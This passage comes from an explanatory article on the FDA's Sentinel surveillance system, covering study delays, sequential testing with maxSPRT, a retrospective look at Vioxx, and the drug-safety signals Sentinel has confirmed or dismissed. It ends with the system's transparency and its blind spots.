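| Cases of a rare harm (2 per 1,000 a year) | 10 | 1 |

In April 2024, the main database was still adding data on 128.7 million people, about 6.4 times as many. It might therefore yield about 65 cases of the rare harm in the diabetes example, but only six or seven in the arthritis one.

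This helps explain why many planned studies have not fully started. According to the Sentinel Operations Center, the FDA planned Sentinel studies at approval for 12 drugs between 2022 and 2024. For seven of them, staff were still monitoring uptake to see whether a study was feasible. One final study was in progress, and the other four were complete or closed.

Some harms also take years to develop, no matter how many people take the drug. At the end of 2024, the FDA was still using Sentinel to study ten serious risks that it had found the system sufficient to assess. Four were cancers, including lymphoma with three different psoriasis drugs.

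### Ustekinumab from approval to answer

Ustekinumab was already on sale for other conditions when the FDA approved it for Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. The agency could have required the manufacturer to study serious infections in Crohn's patients, but it judged that it could study them with Sentinel instead.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| September 2009 | The FDA approves ustekinumab for psoriasis |
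| September 2013 | It approves the drug for psoriatic arthritis |
| September 2016 | It approves the drug for Crohn's disease |
| October 2019 | It approves the drug for ulcerative colitis, another inflammation of the gut |
| 2023 or 2024 | Sentinel completes the infection study in Crohn's disease |
| End of 2024 | The matching study in ulcerative colitis is still in progress |

The Operations Center's assessment gives both 2023 and 2024 as the year the Crohn's study was completed, so the wait was between six and a little over eight years. The FDA then decided to take no action.

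A refresh, a protocol, an analysis and a report together take seven to nine months, judging by the timings in the pancreatitis project. That leaves more than five years to account for, even using the earlier completion date. The FDA probably spent most of that time waiting for enough people with Crohn's disease to start the drug, though more urgent work may also have delayed the study. Data from the years of use in psoriasis could not substitute, because people with Crohn's disease may differ in how prone they are to infection and in what other drugs they take.

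During those years, patients were taking the drug without an answer from Sentinel. But a study by the manufacturer might not have been faster, since it would have had to wait for the same patients to start treatment.

### After the results come in

A finished analysis does not always lead to a quick decision. In 2019, an interim report from a pregnancy registry suggested that modafinil and armodafinil, two drugs that keep people awake, might cause heart defects in babies. The FDA ran two Sentinel analyses in 2019 and 2020, and a third, on other birth defects, in 2022. When the Operations Center published its assessment in September 2025, the agency was still reviewing the 2022 results.

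The review of clozapine moved faster. In September 2023, the FDA began re-examining the drug's safety programme, which required regular blood tests. It presented Sentinel's analyses and other evidence to outside advisers on 19 November 2024, announced on 24 February 2025 that it would end the programme, and did so on 13 June. The process took 21 months, including nearly seven after the advisers voted.

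Neither case was an emergency, and the FDA would presumably act faster on strong evidence of a deadly harm. Still, a faster database would have done little to shorten the last seven months of the clozapine review.

### Testing the data as they arrive

Researchers could also test the data every week instead of waiting for the end of a study, but this raises the risk of false alarms because a harmless drug's results fluctuate by chance. One test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but a researcher who tests every week and stops at the first "significant" result has many chances to get one.

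With a standard test on data that accumulate evenly, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8% after two looks, 14% after five, 19% after ten and 32% after fifty. Ten tests on separate data would give 40%. Repeated looks raise the chance less because each one reuses the data from the one before.

Sequential testing solves this by setting a threshold that allows for repeated looks at the data. The statistician Abraham Wald published the classic method, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945. It compares the hypothesis that the product is harmless with the hypothesis that it multiplies the risk by a number chosen in advance. Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007) explain in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* that if researchers choose a tenfold increase and the vaccine actually doubles the risk, the test may raise the alarm late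 or never.

The maximised version, or maxSPRT, removes the need to guess. At each look it uses whichever increase in risk fits the data best:

LLR(t) = max over r > 1 of ln[P(cases so far | risk ratio r) ÷ P(cases so far | risk ratio 1)].

MaxSPRT uses the same log-likelihood ratio that TreeScan calculates for each diagnosis. TreeScan adjusts its threshold for testing thousands of diagnoses, while maxSPRT adjusts its threshold for testing one diagnosis repeatedly.

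Researchers choose the acceptable chance of a false alarm, usually 5%, and the number of cases at which they will stop if they have found no signal. They then use simulations to find the score that a harmless product would have only a 5% chance of ever exceeding before that limit. A higher limit needs a higher threshold because it allows more checks of the data. In the vaccine study by Lieu and colleagues, the threshold was 2.89 for facial paralysis, with a limit of 15 cases, and 3.39 for seizures, with a limit of 30.

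When there are few cases, researchers can calculate the false-alarm rate exactly. Lieu and colleagues matched each vaccinated adolescent with one who had a routine check-up without the vaccine. If the vaccine does not cause facial paralysis, each case is equally likely to fall in either group. The table shows how many vaccinated cases would trigger an alert if researchers tested after each new case, up to the 15th.

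| Cases among controls | Vaccinated cases needed, ordinary test at every look | Vaccinated cases needed, maxSPRT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | No alert possible |

Twelve cases against three would equal the maxSPRT threshold but not exceed it. Adding up the probabilities of every sequence of cases that leads to an alert gives a false-alarm rate of 7.9% for the ordinary test and 4.8% for maxSPRT. The difference grows with more cases and therefore more looks at the data.

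Testing repeatedly as cases arrive lowers the chance of detecting a real harm. If the vaccine doubles the risk, each case has a two-in-three chance of being in the vaccinated group, and maxSPRT raises an alert within 15 cases only 25% of the time. A single test after all 15 cases, with an alert at 11 or more vaccinated cases, would detect the harm 40% of the time, partly because its false-alarm rate is slightly higher, at 5.9%. But about half of the maxSPRT alerts would come after just five cases.

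### Monitoring vaccines week by week

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, the federal network for monitoring vaccines, used this method to monitor Menactra, the meningitis vaccine that had drawn 15 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Starting in 2005, eight health plans updated their vaccination and diagnosis records every week. Staff compared vaccinated people's illnesses over the 42 days after vaccination with those of the matched controls, and separately with past rates of illness.

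Lieu and colleagues chose outcomes that were serious, clearly defined and plausible, and that doctors had already reported. In earlier pilots, vague complaints such as dizziness had seemed likely to produce false alarms. To try out the system, the researchers also tracked seizures and low platelet counts, which they did not expect the vaccine to cause.

Facial paralysis shows how an apparent harm can fade. By week 12, two vaccinated people and no controls had developed it. A third vaccinated case in week 14 raised the score to 2.08. If the next two cases had also been in vaccinated people, the score would have reached 3.47 and set off an alert. Instead, the next case, in week 16, was in the control group, and the score fell to 0.52, then to zero by week 44. After 106 weeks, there had been five cases among the vaccinated and six among the controls.

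An early alert can rest on as few as two cases. In the comparison with past rates, the first case of low platelets after vaccination came in week 12, when about 0.08 cases were expected. A second case that week would have raised the score to 4.45, above the alert threshold of 2.86. By week 106, there had been two cases against an expected 0.73, and the score was only 0.74. An alert after two cases is therefore a reason to check the patients' charts, but weak grounds for withdrawing a vaccine.

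None of the outcomes reached its threshold in the first two years. Despite weekly updates, this was fairly weak reassurance about Guillain-Barré syndrome, the harm that had prompted the concern, because the plans had given only 119,972 doses.

Lieu and colleagues also applied sequential testing to past data on a rotavirus vaccine that the manufacturer stopped selling in 1999 after reports of intussusception, a bowel obstruction in infants. It would have raised an alert in May 1999, after 16 weeks of surveillance. The reporting system was starting to show the problem at about the same time, so the new method would not have gained much time. Doctors are likely to report intussusception because it is rare and dramatic.

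Vaccines are still much better suited to fast monitoring than most drugs:

- A vaccination has an exact date, while patients may take a painkiller irregularly or stop without telling anyone.
- Many of the suspected harms appear within days or weeks, so nobody has to follow patients for years.
- A campaign can reach a large population at once. If a million people have a vaccine in one month, they supply about 115,000 person-years of six-week follow-up within ten weeks.

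The last figure is more than ten times what the earlier example needed for a new drug, which took nearly four years to collect.

For COVID-19 vaccines, the FDA relied on a sister system, the Biologics Effectiveness and Safety (BEST) Initiative, run by its centre for vaccines and other biological products. The FDA told drug-company negotiators in December 2025 that it had shortened the delay before data became available and linked BEST to 37 state and local immunisation registries. It said 19 BEST studies had contributed to regulatory decisions between 2022 and 2025, including two that contributed to changes in safety labelling.

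### Would it have caught Vioxx sooner?

The early case for Sentinel came partly from a test on old data. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) applied maxSPRT to claims from nine health plans to see when it would have detected five known harms. The method raised alerts for four of them, between 13 and 39 months after surveillance began, and correctly raised none for two drug-and-outcome pairs with no known link. The method did well, but more than a year is a long time to wait for a signal.

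Platt (2007), in *Using health plan data to improve post-marketing safety*, compared heart attacks in new users of Vioxx with the number expected from the rate among naproxen users, adjusting for age, sex and health plan. He used records from plans in the same research network, which covered 7 million people. The alert came in month 34, after 28 heart attacks among new users. The relative risk was then 1.79, so the expected number was about 16. If that expected number were exact, the score would be about 3.9.

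Platt estimated that with 100 million people the alert would have come in the second or third month (34 × 7 ÷ 100 = 2.4 months). This assumes that Vioxx had as many users in its first weeks as later. If the number of users had instead grown steadily from zero, total time on the drug would have risen with the square of the months since launch, and a network 14 times as large would have taken about nine months (34 ÷ √14.3) to collect the same amount of data.

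The harm may also take time to develop. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,218 British Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. Compared with past users, people who had taken the drug continuously for three to six months had a 28% higher risk. For those who had taken it for less than three months, any increase was small and could have been due to chance. If most of the risk comes after three months of use, even a database of the whole country would have struggled to detect it by month three. With the added wait for hospital bills, Platt's estimate looks too optimistic.

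Moslemzadeh and colleagues also asked how soon British records could have revealed the problem. They repeated the analysis with one, two, three, four and five years of data. When they compared current users with past users, the increase in risk first became statistically significant after three years, at 46%. A second design compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before the event with the same patient's use in earlier periods. It gave a signal after two years, when it showed nearly four times the risk.

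The second result deserves some caution because the estimate fell to 1.83 with the full data, and early estimates that cross a threshold tend to be too high. The design can also make a drug's growing popularity look like harm. Soon after a launch, many patients have just started the drug, so they are more likely to be taking it now than six months ago, even if it is safe. The three-year result is probably more reliable, and it is close to Platt's 34 months.

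If the 34 months ran from the drug's launch in May 1999, Platt's alert would have come in February 2002, more than two and a half years before Merck withdrew Vioxx but after the first warning from a trial. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, the FDA had the results of VIGOR, the trial against naproxen, in June 2000, nearly two years before it changed the label. Platt's comparison also used naproxen, so an alert from the health plans would have been open to the same objection as VIGOR, that naproxen was protecting the heart.

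## Which signals has it confirmed or dismissed?

Sentinel has helped dismiss more suspicions than it has confirmed. In December 2025 the FDA told drug-company negotiators that the 784 analyses since 2016 had contributed to 12 drug label changes and one withdrawal. The Sentinel Operations Center counts 86 studies between 2022 and 2024. In 17 of them, the FDA concluded, partly on Sentinel's evidence, that it did not need to act.

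Most of the suspicions came from sources outside Sentinel, such as a doctor's report, a clinical trial or a pregnancy registry. The FDA then used Sentinel to find out whether the harm was real, how common it was or how many people were exposed to it.

### What the numbers count

| Regulatory effect | 2016 to December 2025 | 2022 to 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes to drug labels | 12 | 4 |
| Drug withdrawals | 1 | 1 |
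| Advisory committee meetings or presentations | 8 | 2 |
| Contributions to reviews of drug applications | 8 | 5 |

The longer count also includes four public safety announcements, two contributions to ending special safety programmes, and 46 "post-market safety surveillance activities".

The Sentinel Operations Center defines these effects loosely. A study counts towards a label change if its data contributed to the change, even if the FDA would have made the same change anyway. It counts towards an advisory committee meeting if its results appeared in the background papers. The figures therefore measure how often the FDA used Sentinel's evidence, not how often that evidence changed a decision.

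Neither count identifies the withdrawn drug. The Center mentions one drug that left the market, the opioid painkiller Opana ER, and notes that Sentinel contributed to discussions about drugs of its type. But it lists that contribution under "other regulatory action" rather than in its separate category for withdrawals, so the withdrawn drug in the counts may well be a different one.

Twelve label changes from 784 analyses is a rate of 1.5%, which understates Sentinel's productivity because many analyses only count patients and one study can include several analyses. Completed studies are a fairer basis for comparison. By the end of 2024, the FDA had completed 87 of the drug studies it had publicly disclosed since 2016. Ten of those 87, or about one in nine, had informed a label change, and 27 had ended with the FDA deciding no further action was needed.

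Other figures make Sentinel look more productive than it is. FDA's *Assessment in Support of the Sentinel System* (2022) credits 82 studies with more than 40 regulatory actions in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. Few of those can have been new warnings, because all the label changes, safety announcements, withdrawals and ended programmes from 2016 to December 2025 totalled only 19.

The counts of "completed" work also need careful reading. An earlier report from the Sentinel Operations Center, *An Assessment of the Sentinel System*, counted 133 combinations of a drug and a possible harm that ARIA had taken on between 2016 and 2021, of which 54 were completed. The later report covers a narrower group, the serious risks that the FDA chose to study itself when it might otherwise have required the manufacturer to study them. There were 26 of these by the end of 2024, and the Sentinel Operations Center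 lists 16 as completed. Eight of the 16 concern a single product, an alcohol injection used in a heart procedure.

Another two "completed" assessments concern Annovera, a contraceptive vaginal ring, but Sentinel never ran the planned study for either. Four women in the ring's main trial had developed blood clots in their veins, a rate of 24.1 per 10,000 woman-years. The reported rate for NuvaRing, an older ring, was 5.4. At that rate, a trial of this size would have had about 0.9 cases on average, and four or more would occur by chance about once in 75 trials. The FDA planned to monitor clots with sequential testing, but few women used the ring. The manufacturer then proposed a study that would use similar claims data, add records of weight and smoking, and check cases against medical charts. The FDA sensibly closed its own study in favour of that one, but as a result at least two of the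 "completed" assessments produced no answer.

### Harms it helped to confirm or measure

Doctors have long known that beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, can cause low blood sugar. The FDA became more concerned about children after it found a published report of severe low blood sugar in a baby taking the beta-blocker nadolol for a haemangioma, a growth made of blood vessels. The agency knew little about how many other children took these drugs, or why.

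The Sentinel Initiative's *Drug Studies*, the FDA's public list of its studies and their outcomes, reports that only 2% of beta-blocker use in children was for FDA-approved purposes, and that children aged five or under seemed more prone to low blood sugar after starting the drugs. The FDA combined these results with its reporting database, published cases and records from poison centres. It then approved label changes for all beta-blockers, warning about the risk in children and in anyone who cannot describe the symptoms.

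Sentinel's main contribution was to show the scale of unapproved use. The evidence for a causal link came from several sources and from what doctors already knew about the drugs. But without the usage data, the FDA might have treated the baby's illness as a problem with one drug used for one condition.

In another case, the FDA used Sentinel to study a drug's risk before the drug was on sale. Sotagliflozin is one of the SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs that can cause ketoacidosis, and its manufacturer wanted approval for people with type 1 diabetes. Doctors were already prescribing other drugs in the class to such patients without FDA approval for that use, so the FDA could check how often those patients had ketoacidosis. In 2018 it found that the rate was higher than the sotagliflozin trials had led it to expect, and it presented this result to its advisers in January 2019.

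The manufacturer later sought approval for people with both type 1 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. The FDA looked again and found that the ketoacidosis rate in type 1 patients who started these drugs had not fallen between 2013 and 2024. The rate also rose as kidney disease advanced, whether or not patients took the drugs. In October 2024 the advisers voted 11 to 3 that the available data did not show that the benefits outweighed the risks. By September 2025 the FDA had not approved the drug for this use.

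The FDA relied mainly on unadjusted rates, which would be a weakness in most Sentinel studies. It had tried matching patients with mild and advanced kidney disease on a propensity score, but 56% of those with advanced disease had no match. Unadjusted rates were arguably more useful here, because the advisers needed to know how much ketoacidosis to expect among the people who would take the drug, and adjusted rates would have described patients rarely seen in practice. However, the data could not show whether kidney disease changes the drug's effect on the risk of ketoacidosis.

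Sentinel found one of its clearest differences between drugs when it compared three anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots, in about 173,000 people under 65 with atrial fibrillation. An earlier FDA study of Medicare patients had favoured apixaban and dabigatran over rivaroxaban. Before turning to younger patients, researchers repeated that study in Sentinel's Medicare data to check that the system gave comparable results. The Sentinel Initiative reports these hazard ratios for the younger group:

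| Comparison | Outcome | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rivaroxaban against apixaban | Major bleeding outside the skull | 1.91 (1.56–2.34) |
| Rivaroxaban against apixaban | Stomach or bowel bleeding | 1.92 (1.54–2.39) |
| Rivaroxaban against apixaban | Stroke caused by a clot | 1.05 (0.77–1.44) |
| Dabigatran against apixaban | Stroke caused by a clot | 1.74 (1.13–2.68) |
| Rivaroxaban against dabigatran | Stroke caused by a clot | 0.61 (0.39–0.94) |

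The bleeding result is strong. A hidden factor that doubled bleeding risk could explain a ratio of 1.91 only if at least 91% of the rivaroxaban patients had it and none of the apixaban patients did. The result also matches the earlier study in older people.

The dabigatran result is less certain. The study compared three pairs of drugs on four outcomes, so one or two of the 12 comparisons could look significant by chance. Dabigatran did worse than both other drugs, but the two comparisons used largely the same dabigatran patients, so the second adds little independent support. The Medicare study had found no such problem in people over 65.

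The FDA took no action on any of these results and published no detailed reason. Bleeding is an expected risk of any drug that prevents clots, and the agency may have considered the choice between approved drugs to be up to doctors. The case shows that the count of label changes can leave out useful findings, since a doctor choosing between apixaban and rivaroxaban for a 55-year-old would want to know that one carries nearly twice the bleeding risk.

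The FDA sometimes uses Sentinel to check whether its warnings about known harms work. Ferric carboxymaltose, an iron infusion, can cause a dangerous drop in blood phosphate. The label had warned of this since 2020, with an update in 2023. In Sentinel's records from 2017 to 2024, patients had a phosphate test in the 30 days before only 8.9% of infusions and in the 30 days after only 5.8%. Testing increased slowly over those years. After also reviewing reports of harm and data on the drug's use, the FDA required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind.

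The FDA also used Sentinel to see how many people faced a known danger from the COVID-19 treatment Paxlovid, which interacts with many common medicines. More than half of eligible patients may have been taking one of those medicines. Most could have paused the other medicine or taken less of it, but only if someone noticed the interaction. The FDA included the finding in its review of Paxlovid and added a boxed warning about interactions.

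### Suspicions it helped to dismiss

In July 2023 the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people taking GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes Ozempic and Wegovy. Reports alone could not show whether the drugs were the cause, especially when the drugs were so widely used and heavily publicised.

Sentinel compared rates of intentional self-harm between adults with type 2 diabetes who started a GLP-1 drug and those who started another kind of diabetes drug. After adjustment, there were 1.13 cases per 1,000 person-years on GLP-1 drugs and 1.22 on SGLT2 inhibitors, with a hazard ratio of 0.93 (95% interval 0.81 to 1.08). Compared with DPP-4 inhibitors, the hazard ratio for GLP-1 drugs was 0.94 (0.82 to 1.07). The results were similar in patients who had both diabetes and obesity.

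The FDA had also combined the results of the manufacturers' trials and reviewed other published studies. On 13 January 2026 it asked the manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from the weight-loss drugs Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound.

The Sentinel study's main comparisons involved people with diabetes, but the warning was on drugs for weight loss. For people with obesity and no diabetes, the FDA only described how often self-harm occurred. Insurance claims also record self-harm injuries much more reliably than suicidal thoughts. The trials helped fill both gaps, so the decision looks well founded, but Sentinel's evidence alone would not have been enough.

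In 2018, FDA staff noticed that reports of sudden unexplained death were arriving at a much higher rate for one antipsychotic injection, paliperidone, than for another, risperidone. This was odd because the body turns risperidone into paliperidone, so the two should have similar risks.

Researchers used Medicare data from 2010 to 2022 to compare deaths within 14 and 28 days of a first injection. The data covered more than 84,000 patients starting paliperidone, 44,000 starting risperidone and 62,000 starting an older drug, haloperidol. The groups differed greatly in age, with 90% of paliperidone patients under 65, compared with 66% of risperidone patients. After weighting the groups to make them comparable, researchers found no statistically significant increase in deaths with paliperidone, according to the Sentinel Initiative. The FDA took no action.

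The study counted deaths from any cause, which makes a rise in one kind of death harder to detect. If sudden unexplained deaths made up a tenth of all deaths in those weeks, doubling them would raise the total by only 10%. Still, a real difference is unlikely, because the pharmacology gave little reason to expect one and reporting rates are known to vary for reasons unrelated to a drug's safety.

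Modafinil and armodafinil came under suspicion of causing birth defects because heart defects were more common among babies in the pregnancy registry than in a programme that records birth defects in Atlanta. The registry was small, and the women in it may have differed from Atlanta mothers in other ways. The Sentinel Operations Center reports that Sentinel found no link between the drugs and heart defects or other birth defects. It gives no risk ratios or confidence intervals, so the result could be anything from a precise ratio near 1 to a very uncertain estimate.

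Differences in patients' ages explained another suspected harm. Sinuva, a steroid implant for nasal polyps, seemed to cause more glaucoma, cataracts and raised eye pressure than Propel, a similar implant. But Sinuva patients were older, and within each age group the two implants had comparable rates.

### The heartburn drugs that seemed both harmful and protective

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, published studies suggested that proton pump inhibitors might make the disease worse. The FDA used Sentinel to compare people taking them with people taking famotidine, another heartburn drug, between April and December 2020. The Sentinel Initiative gives these hazard ratios for going to hospital with COVID-19:

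| Patients | First analysis (95% interval) | Later analyses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial insurance | 1.55 (1.11–2.18) | 0.96 to 1.02 |
| Medicare | 0.83 (0.72–0.95) | 0.93 to 0.99 |

In the first analysis, the drugs appeared to raise the risk by 55% in one group and lower it by 17% in the other. Both results were statistically significant. If the true effect had been the same in both groups, chance would have produced a gap this wide less than once in 1,000 studies.

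Researchers then repeated the study with more patient characteristics in the propensity score, including some chosen by the automated method. They also extended the study into 2023 for Medicare and 2024 for commercial insurance. The apparent harm disappeared, as did most of the apparent benefit. A separate FDA study in Medicare data, which used a different design, also found no link, and the agency decided not to act.

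The FDA blames the first results on inadequate adjustment for confounding. That is probably right, but the researchers added more years of data at the same time as they improved the adjustment. By 2023 most Americans had been vaccinated or infected, so the extra years may have changed the results independently.

Because the results conflicted, the FDA could tell that something was wrong. With only the commercial data, the agency would have seen a statistically significant 55% increase in a large database, consistent with published studies, and might have issued a warning. A network like Sentinel can test the same question in separate populations, but this helps only if researchers examine each partner's results before combining them.

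### How much harm could a reassuring study miss?

A study that finds no increase in risk may have shown that any harm is small, or it may have had too few patients to tell. The upper end of the confidence interval helps to distinguish the two because it is the largest increase reasonably compatible with the data, assuming chance is the only source of error.

| Question | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Largest compatible increase |
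| --- | --- | --- |
| Ustekinumab and serious infection, against other biological drugs | 0.88 (0.80–0.96) | None |
| GLP-1 drugs and self-harm, against SGLT2 inhibitors | 0.93 (0.81–1.08) | 8% |
| Rivaroxaban and stroke, against apixaban | 1.05 (0.77–1.44) | 44% |

The first result comes from the long-delayed study of ustekinumab in Crohn's disease. The FDA wanted to rule out a doubling of serious infections, and the study easily did. Serious infections occurred in 44.1 patients per 1,000 patient-years on ustekinumab and 51.6 on the other drugs. Taken literally, the confidence interval suggests that patients on ustekinumab had a lower risk. The FDA claimed only that the existing label was adequate. That was wise, because such a modest difference could come from doctors giving the drugs to different kinds of patients.

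In the self-harm study, an 8% increase on a rate of 1.22 per 1,000 would mean about one extra case for every 10,000 people treated for a year. That risk is small, but among millions of patients it would still mean hundreds of extra cases a year. The finding of "no significant difference" in the stroke comparison is much less reassuring, because patients on rivaroxaban could plausibly have anywhere from 23% fewer to 44% more strokes than patients on apixaban.

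Bias can widen the range further. The first heartburn study's interval for commercial patients ran from 1.11 to 2.18, which excluded the later estimates. The review of 106 pairs of trials and imitations found that studies using claims alone gave ratios about 11% too low on average. If the self-harm study had the same error, the largest increase compatible with its results would be 21% instead of 8% (1.08 ÷ 0.89 = 1.21). The ustekinumab study would still rule out a doubling by a wide margin (0.96 ÷ 0.89 = 1.08).

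Unadjusted rates are even less reassuring. After trials showed that tirzepatide (Mounjaro) raised heart rate, the FDA used Sentinel to describe how often people with type 2 diabetes were hospitalized with a fast or irregular heartbeat after starting it or a similar drug. The rate for Mounjaro was 472 per 10,000 patient-years, slightly below the 488 for Ozempic. But the rate for Wegovy was only 137, even though it contains the same active ingredient as Ozempic, semaglutide. That gap probably has more to do with small numbers and who takes each product than with the drugs. The Sentinel Initiative acknowledges that the study gave no definitive answer. The FDA decided against another study, partly because a large heart-safety trial was due to report results.

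Some Sentinel studies are inconclusive. A pregnancy registry raised concerns about heart and urinary defects in babies whose mothers took fingolimod, a drug for multiple sclerosis, but Sentinel had data on too few exposed pregnancies to draw any conclusion. This is very different from finding no link, although neither result confirms a harm.

Two large trials found that canagliflozin, an SGLT2 inhibitor, roughly doubled the risk of losing part of a leg or foot. The FDA checked whether Sentinel could test for this risk across all SGLT2 inhibitors, but too few people had started taking the drugs by May 2016, so it began a separate study in Medicare data. In 2017 it required a boxed warning for canagliflozin because of the trials, and in 2020 it removed the box after more trials and observational studies had reported. Sentinel played little part in either decision, although it was built to answer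 this kind of question.

### Why did labels change when Sentinel found no increase?

The FDA may add a warning to a drug's label even when Sentinel's results are reassuring. It began to suspect levetiracetam, an epilepsy drug, after receiving reports of severe allergic reactions in people taking it, including angioedema (sudden swelling under the skin). Sentinel compared new users of levetiracetam with people starting other epilepsy drugs and found similar rates of angioedema. The FDA still added the risk to the label in April 2017.

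The other epilepsy drugs in the comparison already carried a warning about angioedema, so a similar rate with levetiracetam suggested that it should carry one too.

Vedolizumab, a drug for inflammatory bowel disease, is harder to judge. European regulators could not rule out that it had caused interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. In January 2023, the FDA opened its own review, which also covered natalizumab, a related drug. Sentinel found about the same rate of interstitial lung disease in patients taking either drug as in inflammatory bowel disease patients on other advanced treatments.

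The FDA also had 18 reports involving the two drugs and 21 published cases involving vedolizumab. In April 2024 it approved adding the lung conditions to the section of vedolizumab's label for problems reported after approval, a much milder step than a boxed warning.

Case reports can contain clinical details that a rate leaves out, such as whether a patient recovered after stopping the drug and fell ill again on restarting it. A drug could also cause a handful of cases without noticeably raising a population's rate. So the FDA was probably right not to let Sentinel's result block the label change. But a label change that follows a Sentinel study does not mean that Sentinel confirmed the harm, and the study may even have found evidence against it.

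### Ending restrictions

Sentinel has also helped the FDA remove safety rules. For some risky drugs, the agency requires a programme that might include training for doctors or regular tests for patients. These programmes can protect patients, but they also make the drugs harder to get.

The FDA approved alosetron, a drug for women with severe irritable bowel syndrome, in 2000. The manufacturer withdrew it shortly afterwards because of reports of ischaemic colitis, in which poor blood flow damages the bowel. It returned in 2002 with restrictions. The FDA loosened these in 2016, making training optional and no longer requiring a special sticker on prescriptions.

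Sentinel then estimated how often women starting alosetron between 2016 and 2020 developed ischaemic colitis. The Sentinel Operations Center reported that the rates were consistent with those already on the label. The FDA used this and other evidence to end the programmes for the brand-name and generic versions. The evidence was fairly persuasive because it came from a period when the rules were already weaker.

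The case for ending the mycophenolate programme was less direct. The drug prevents the body from rejecting a transplanted organ, but it can cause miscarriage and birth defects. Sentinel found that, over 11 years, women had taken it in only 604 of about 7.4 million pregnancies, or roughly one in 12,000. Among women with transplants, about 14% took it while pregnant, compared with about 40% of similar women who were not pregnant. The FDA cited these results when it decided that the programme was no longer necessary.

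But the programme was in force while many of these women were avoiding the drug, and it may have been one reason they did. Low exposure during the programme does not show that exposure will stay low afterwards, though doctors and patients may now know the danger well enough to keep it low. The FDA could check by using Sentinel to repeat the count a few years after the programme's end.

The clozapine review had wider support. The FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the programme's requirement to document blood tests was unnecessary for safe use of the drug.

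Sentinel can also show that a planned study has little chance of succeeding. The FDA had ordered the manufacturer of siponimod, a multiple sclerosis drug, to run two pregnancy studies. Among 3.6 million pregnancies, Sentinel found fewer than 11 exposed to the drug. The agency released the company from both studies and required a simpler, descriptive one instead.

### Is that a good return?

The first argument against Sentinel is that it has not made the discoveries reformers wanted. They wanted a system that would detect the next drug like Vioxx before it harmed many people. In the cases above, the first suspicion came from a trial, a registry, a report or an FDA reviewer. The scans for unexpected harms have not changed this. The Sentinel Initiative now also lists completed scans of infliximab biosimilars, two constipation drugs and an eye drug, and none identified a new safety concern.

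A sceptic could add that Sentinel's results rarely settle a case by themselves. Those on beta-blockers, GLP-1 drugs and alosetron were all accompanied by evidence from other sources. The FDA changed vedolizumab's label anyway, and it took no action when Sentinel found a large difference in bleeding between two widely used anticoagulants.

The FDA sees the system as "a vital component of FDA's regulatory toolset". It argues that Sentinel's value includes reassurance, work on COVID-19 and data for other federal agencies, as well as new warnings. It also says that reusable programs can often answer a question in months, where a fully customised study might take years.

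A system that shows a suspicion to be unfounded can protect patients even if no label changes. If doctors and patients react to a misleading signal by stopping an effective treatment, the warning may cause more illness than it prevents. Recalls of valsartan, a blood-pressure drug, showed how strongly people can react to a warning. In 2018 regulators found that some batches contained impurities that might cause cancer. Use of the drug fell substantially in the United States, Canada and Denmark, even though uncontaminated versions were still available. Many patients seem to have switched to similar drugs.

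Sentinel's protective effect is much harder to estimate. The FDA would need to show what it would have done without each reassuring study. In the GLP-1 case, the labels already carried a warning, and the FDA asked for its removal after the studies came in. In the paliperidone case, staff might well have dismissed the signal on pharmacological grounds alone. The published outcomes rarely include this information.

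The lack of discoveries is also weaker evidence against Sentinel than it looks, because a drug as harmful as Vioxx may not have become popular since 2016, or trials may have caught the problem first. But the FDA can't count the absence of such a disaster as a success. The best evidence that Sentinel can detect a large harm comes from results like the one for rivaroxaban, where it found that bleeding doubled, as an earlier study had.

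### Can outsiders check the record?

The Sentinel Operations Center says that the results of all ARIA analyses are public, as is the program code for the studies that compare groups. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers published 51 papers and gave 120 presentations or posters about the system. The FDA is also more open about failed studies than many research programmes are. Its list of studies includes several that failed, such as those of fingolimod and Annovera, and gives the reasons.

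The same report, however, lists some early-stage studies only as "Non-Public Information". Its table of safety signals includes a 2023 entry on combined hormonal contraceptives with the suspected harm blacked out. The public list of studies now shows an ongoing study of blood clots in women taking these contraceptives, which probably concerns the same signal. Across the two assessments covering 2016 to 2024, the FDA withheld the details of 31 safety concerns and 23 drug studies.

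There is a reasonable argument for some of this secrecy, mainly while a study is under way. An unconfirmed suspicion about contraceptives could lead women to stop taking them, and an unplanned pregnancy carries its own risk of blood clots. Once the study is finished, publishing the suspicion together with the result is unlikely to mislead many people.

The record is also hard to use because the FDA has no single public database of every safety concern it has considered, and its terms vary between documents. Some totals count analyses, some count studies and some count pairs of a drug and a harm, and the FDA mixes calendar and fiscal years. An outsider can't reliably work out how many suspicions Sentinel has tested, how many of those tests gave a clear answer, or even which drug the FDA withdrew.

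## Which harms can it not see?

Sentinel works best when a harm, such as a blood clot, sends an insured patient to hospital soon after a prescription and has a diagnosis code that doctors use reliably. Cancers, birth defects and deaths at home are much harder to study. The FDA has a record of these gaps because it must decide whether Sentinel could answer a question about a drug's safety before it can order a company to study it. *Six Years of the US Food and Drug Administration's Postmarket Active Risk* (Maro, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports 197 findings between 2016 and 2021 that ARIA, Sentinel's main system, was insufficient. Slides from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy workshop list 330 safety concerns in total for those years, so ARIA was insufficient for about 60% of them.

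### The legal test

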